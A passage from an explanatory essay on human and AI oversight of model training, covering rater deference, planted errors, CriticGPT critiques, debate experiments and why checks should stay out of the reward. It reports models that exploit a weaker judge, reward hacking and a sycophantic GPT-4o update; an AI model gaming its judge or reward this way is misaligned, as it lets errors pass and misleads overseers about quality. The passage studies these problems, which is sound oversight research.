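Another remedy is to make people reach their own judgement before they see the machine's. Shi and colleagues show why this might matter. In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from a model, each with a short rationale. In another, a model divided the task into parts and filled in most of them. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 62.5% without help and 61.7% and 64.5% with it. But accuracy rose on questions that the model had got right when working alone and fell on those it had got wrong, from 36.7% to 20.6% with the candidate answers and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the divided task. The researchers did not design these comparisons to establish cause and effect.

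Deference to the model doesn't seem to explain all of the raters' errors. Raters saw the candidate answers in shuffled order and weren't told which one the model favoured. Yet on a set of questions about lying, when the model's favourite was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who picked a listed answer chose the right one only 11% of the time. Random guessing among three answers would have been right 33% of the time. The wrong answer must have looked better to them, either because of its wording or because people and the model shared a misconception.

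Shi and colleagues propose asking people for a judgement before showing them any advice, but they did not test this. They cite a 2021 study that found such "cognitive forcing" measures can reduce over-reliance on AI, and a fact-checking study in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict. Making an independent judgement first stops people from copying an error, but it does not give them knowledge they lack, so it probably helps less against subtle errors.

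Planting errors can help when people stop looking because errors are rare. If only 2% of the outputs in a rating queue were wrong, a company could plant errors until 10% were. The signal detection calculation suggests that raters would then catch more of the real errors, but only if they couldn't tell the planted ones from the real ones. They would also reject about 1% of correct outputs.

Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often, because the operator would then stop trusting the system. Her warning applies more strongly to users than to paid raters, who can know that their queue contains tests without losing confidence in the finished product. A user who was deliberately given wrong medical advice would have good reason to stop trusting its source, and might act on the advice before learning it was wrong.

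People who learn to find planted errors may also overlook the errors a model makes naturally. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written programs and check that an AI critic sometimes missed them. These bugs were harder to find and usually more serious than the natural errors raters had already caught, but they were not typical of the mistakes models make.

### Critiques that point to errors

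Critiques can help against subtle errors by showing raters problems they might otherwise miss. McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review, but CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs inserted in the code. The researchers attributed the contractors' lower scores mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

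Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, but they also reported more invented bugs, though fewer than CriticGPT did by itself. A critique can therefore reduce the false-approval rate while leading people to reject more good work. McAleese and colleagues did not train a new model on the better ratings. They assumed that catching more bugs would improve training and warned that a critic could introduce consistent biases.

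CriticGPT was also trained on contractors' ratings of its critiques, so it could have learned to make criticisms that only sounded right. When bugs had been inserted into a program, raters knew what was wrong and could check whether a critique had found it. Raters agreed with each other less about critiques of unaltered programs, and critics trained only on such programs performed much worse in the researchers' automated tests.

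### Debate between two models

In debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge chooses between them. Unlike a lone advisor, each model has an opponent that can expose a false claim. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested this on reading-comprehension questions with judges who could not see the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after talking to a single advisor, and 60% without help.

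Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, partly by best-of-N sampling, in which another model picked the most convincing of up to 16 versions of each argument. More optimisation made an AI judge less accurate with a lone advisor, because arguments for wrong answers improved more than arguments for right ones, but more accurate with two debaters, because arguments for the right answer improved more. The experiment isolates the effect of the opponent quite well, but it selected among finished arguments without training the models, and the judges in this part were models. A tool also marked which quotations appeared in the story. Without it, as they acknowledge, a debater could have invented a different story that the judge could not check.

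Later results with human judges are less impressive. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing a single advisor, whether they began with mainstream or sceptical views. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, while a single advisor did not help. But judges chose between two answers, so 57.6% is only moderately better than chance. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), whose title is much less favourable to debate, had 369 people judge which of two sides had accused the real culprit in a story.

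Debate helps AI judges less reliably. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that chance could explain. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured false approval directly on programming and logic puzzles, where the judge could see the whole problem. One model proposed a solution, a second said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged. In three of five combinations of models, adding the critic cut false approval by 7 to 10 points compared with having the proposer defend its own answer, and the rate at which the judge rejected correct solutions changed little.

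The other two combinations showed no benefit. In both, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct from incorrect, and the judge checked less once it had the critic's opinion, often summarising the disagreement without testing it. A person who relies on a colleague's review can make the same mistake. Elasky and colleagues also found that rebuttals added no measurable benefit and that a single independent critique gave most of the benefit at a lower cost. Their explanation of when critics help is tentative because they tested only five combinations.

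### Keeping a check out of training

A check is a useful measure while it can still catch the errors that training leaves behind. Once its verdict becomes the reward, training favours the errors the check misses. Suppose an AI critique helps the rested rater with half of the 20 subtle errors in the example, so the rater approves 10% of that half and still approves 70% of the other. Before training, the rater approves 22% of wrong answers with the critique and 34% without it.

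| Approvals used for one training pass | Wrong answers per 100 | Share of them accepted with the critique | Wrong answers accepted with the critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater alone | 27 | 35% | 9.5 |
| Rater with critique | 20 | 48% | 9.5 |

Using the critique in training produces a better model, with 20 errors instead of 27. But the rater with the critique now misses almost half of those 20 errors, and about the same number get through. Training on the critique has made it less useful for checking the model. Developers could still benefit from this training if they had another way to check the finished model. Otherwise, they might take the higher approval rate as proof that few errors remain.

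Debate faces the same problem when the judge's verdicts are used as the reward. Carro and colleagues describe two recent experiments. In one, debate training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. An opponent makes it harder for errors to win approval, but errors that both the opponent and the judge miss can still be rewarded.

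The most useful checks to keep out of training are those that catch errors the training reward misses, such as specialists' judgements or outcomes that arrive later. Training on the delayed shopping ratings described earlier improved a chatbot, but a company could reserve some outcomes for testing only. OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update was not independent of the training reward in this way.

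People who review single answers cannot do this work alone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one report, from systemic oversight, in which developers follow a system's behaviour across many cases and can retrain or redesign it. A tired reviewer can take a break, but seeing that errors are moving towards the cases reviewers miss requires comparing many outputs, and only developers can change the reward.

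A check that developers keep out of the reward can still lose some of its independence. If they try ten versions of a model and release the one that scores best, they are selecting on the check, though much less strongly than if it had scored every answer during training. If they adjust the training each time a version fails, the selection gets stronger with every attempt. Planted errors therefore need replacing, and specialists who test every version may need replacing too.
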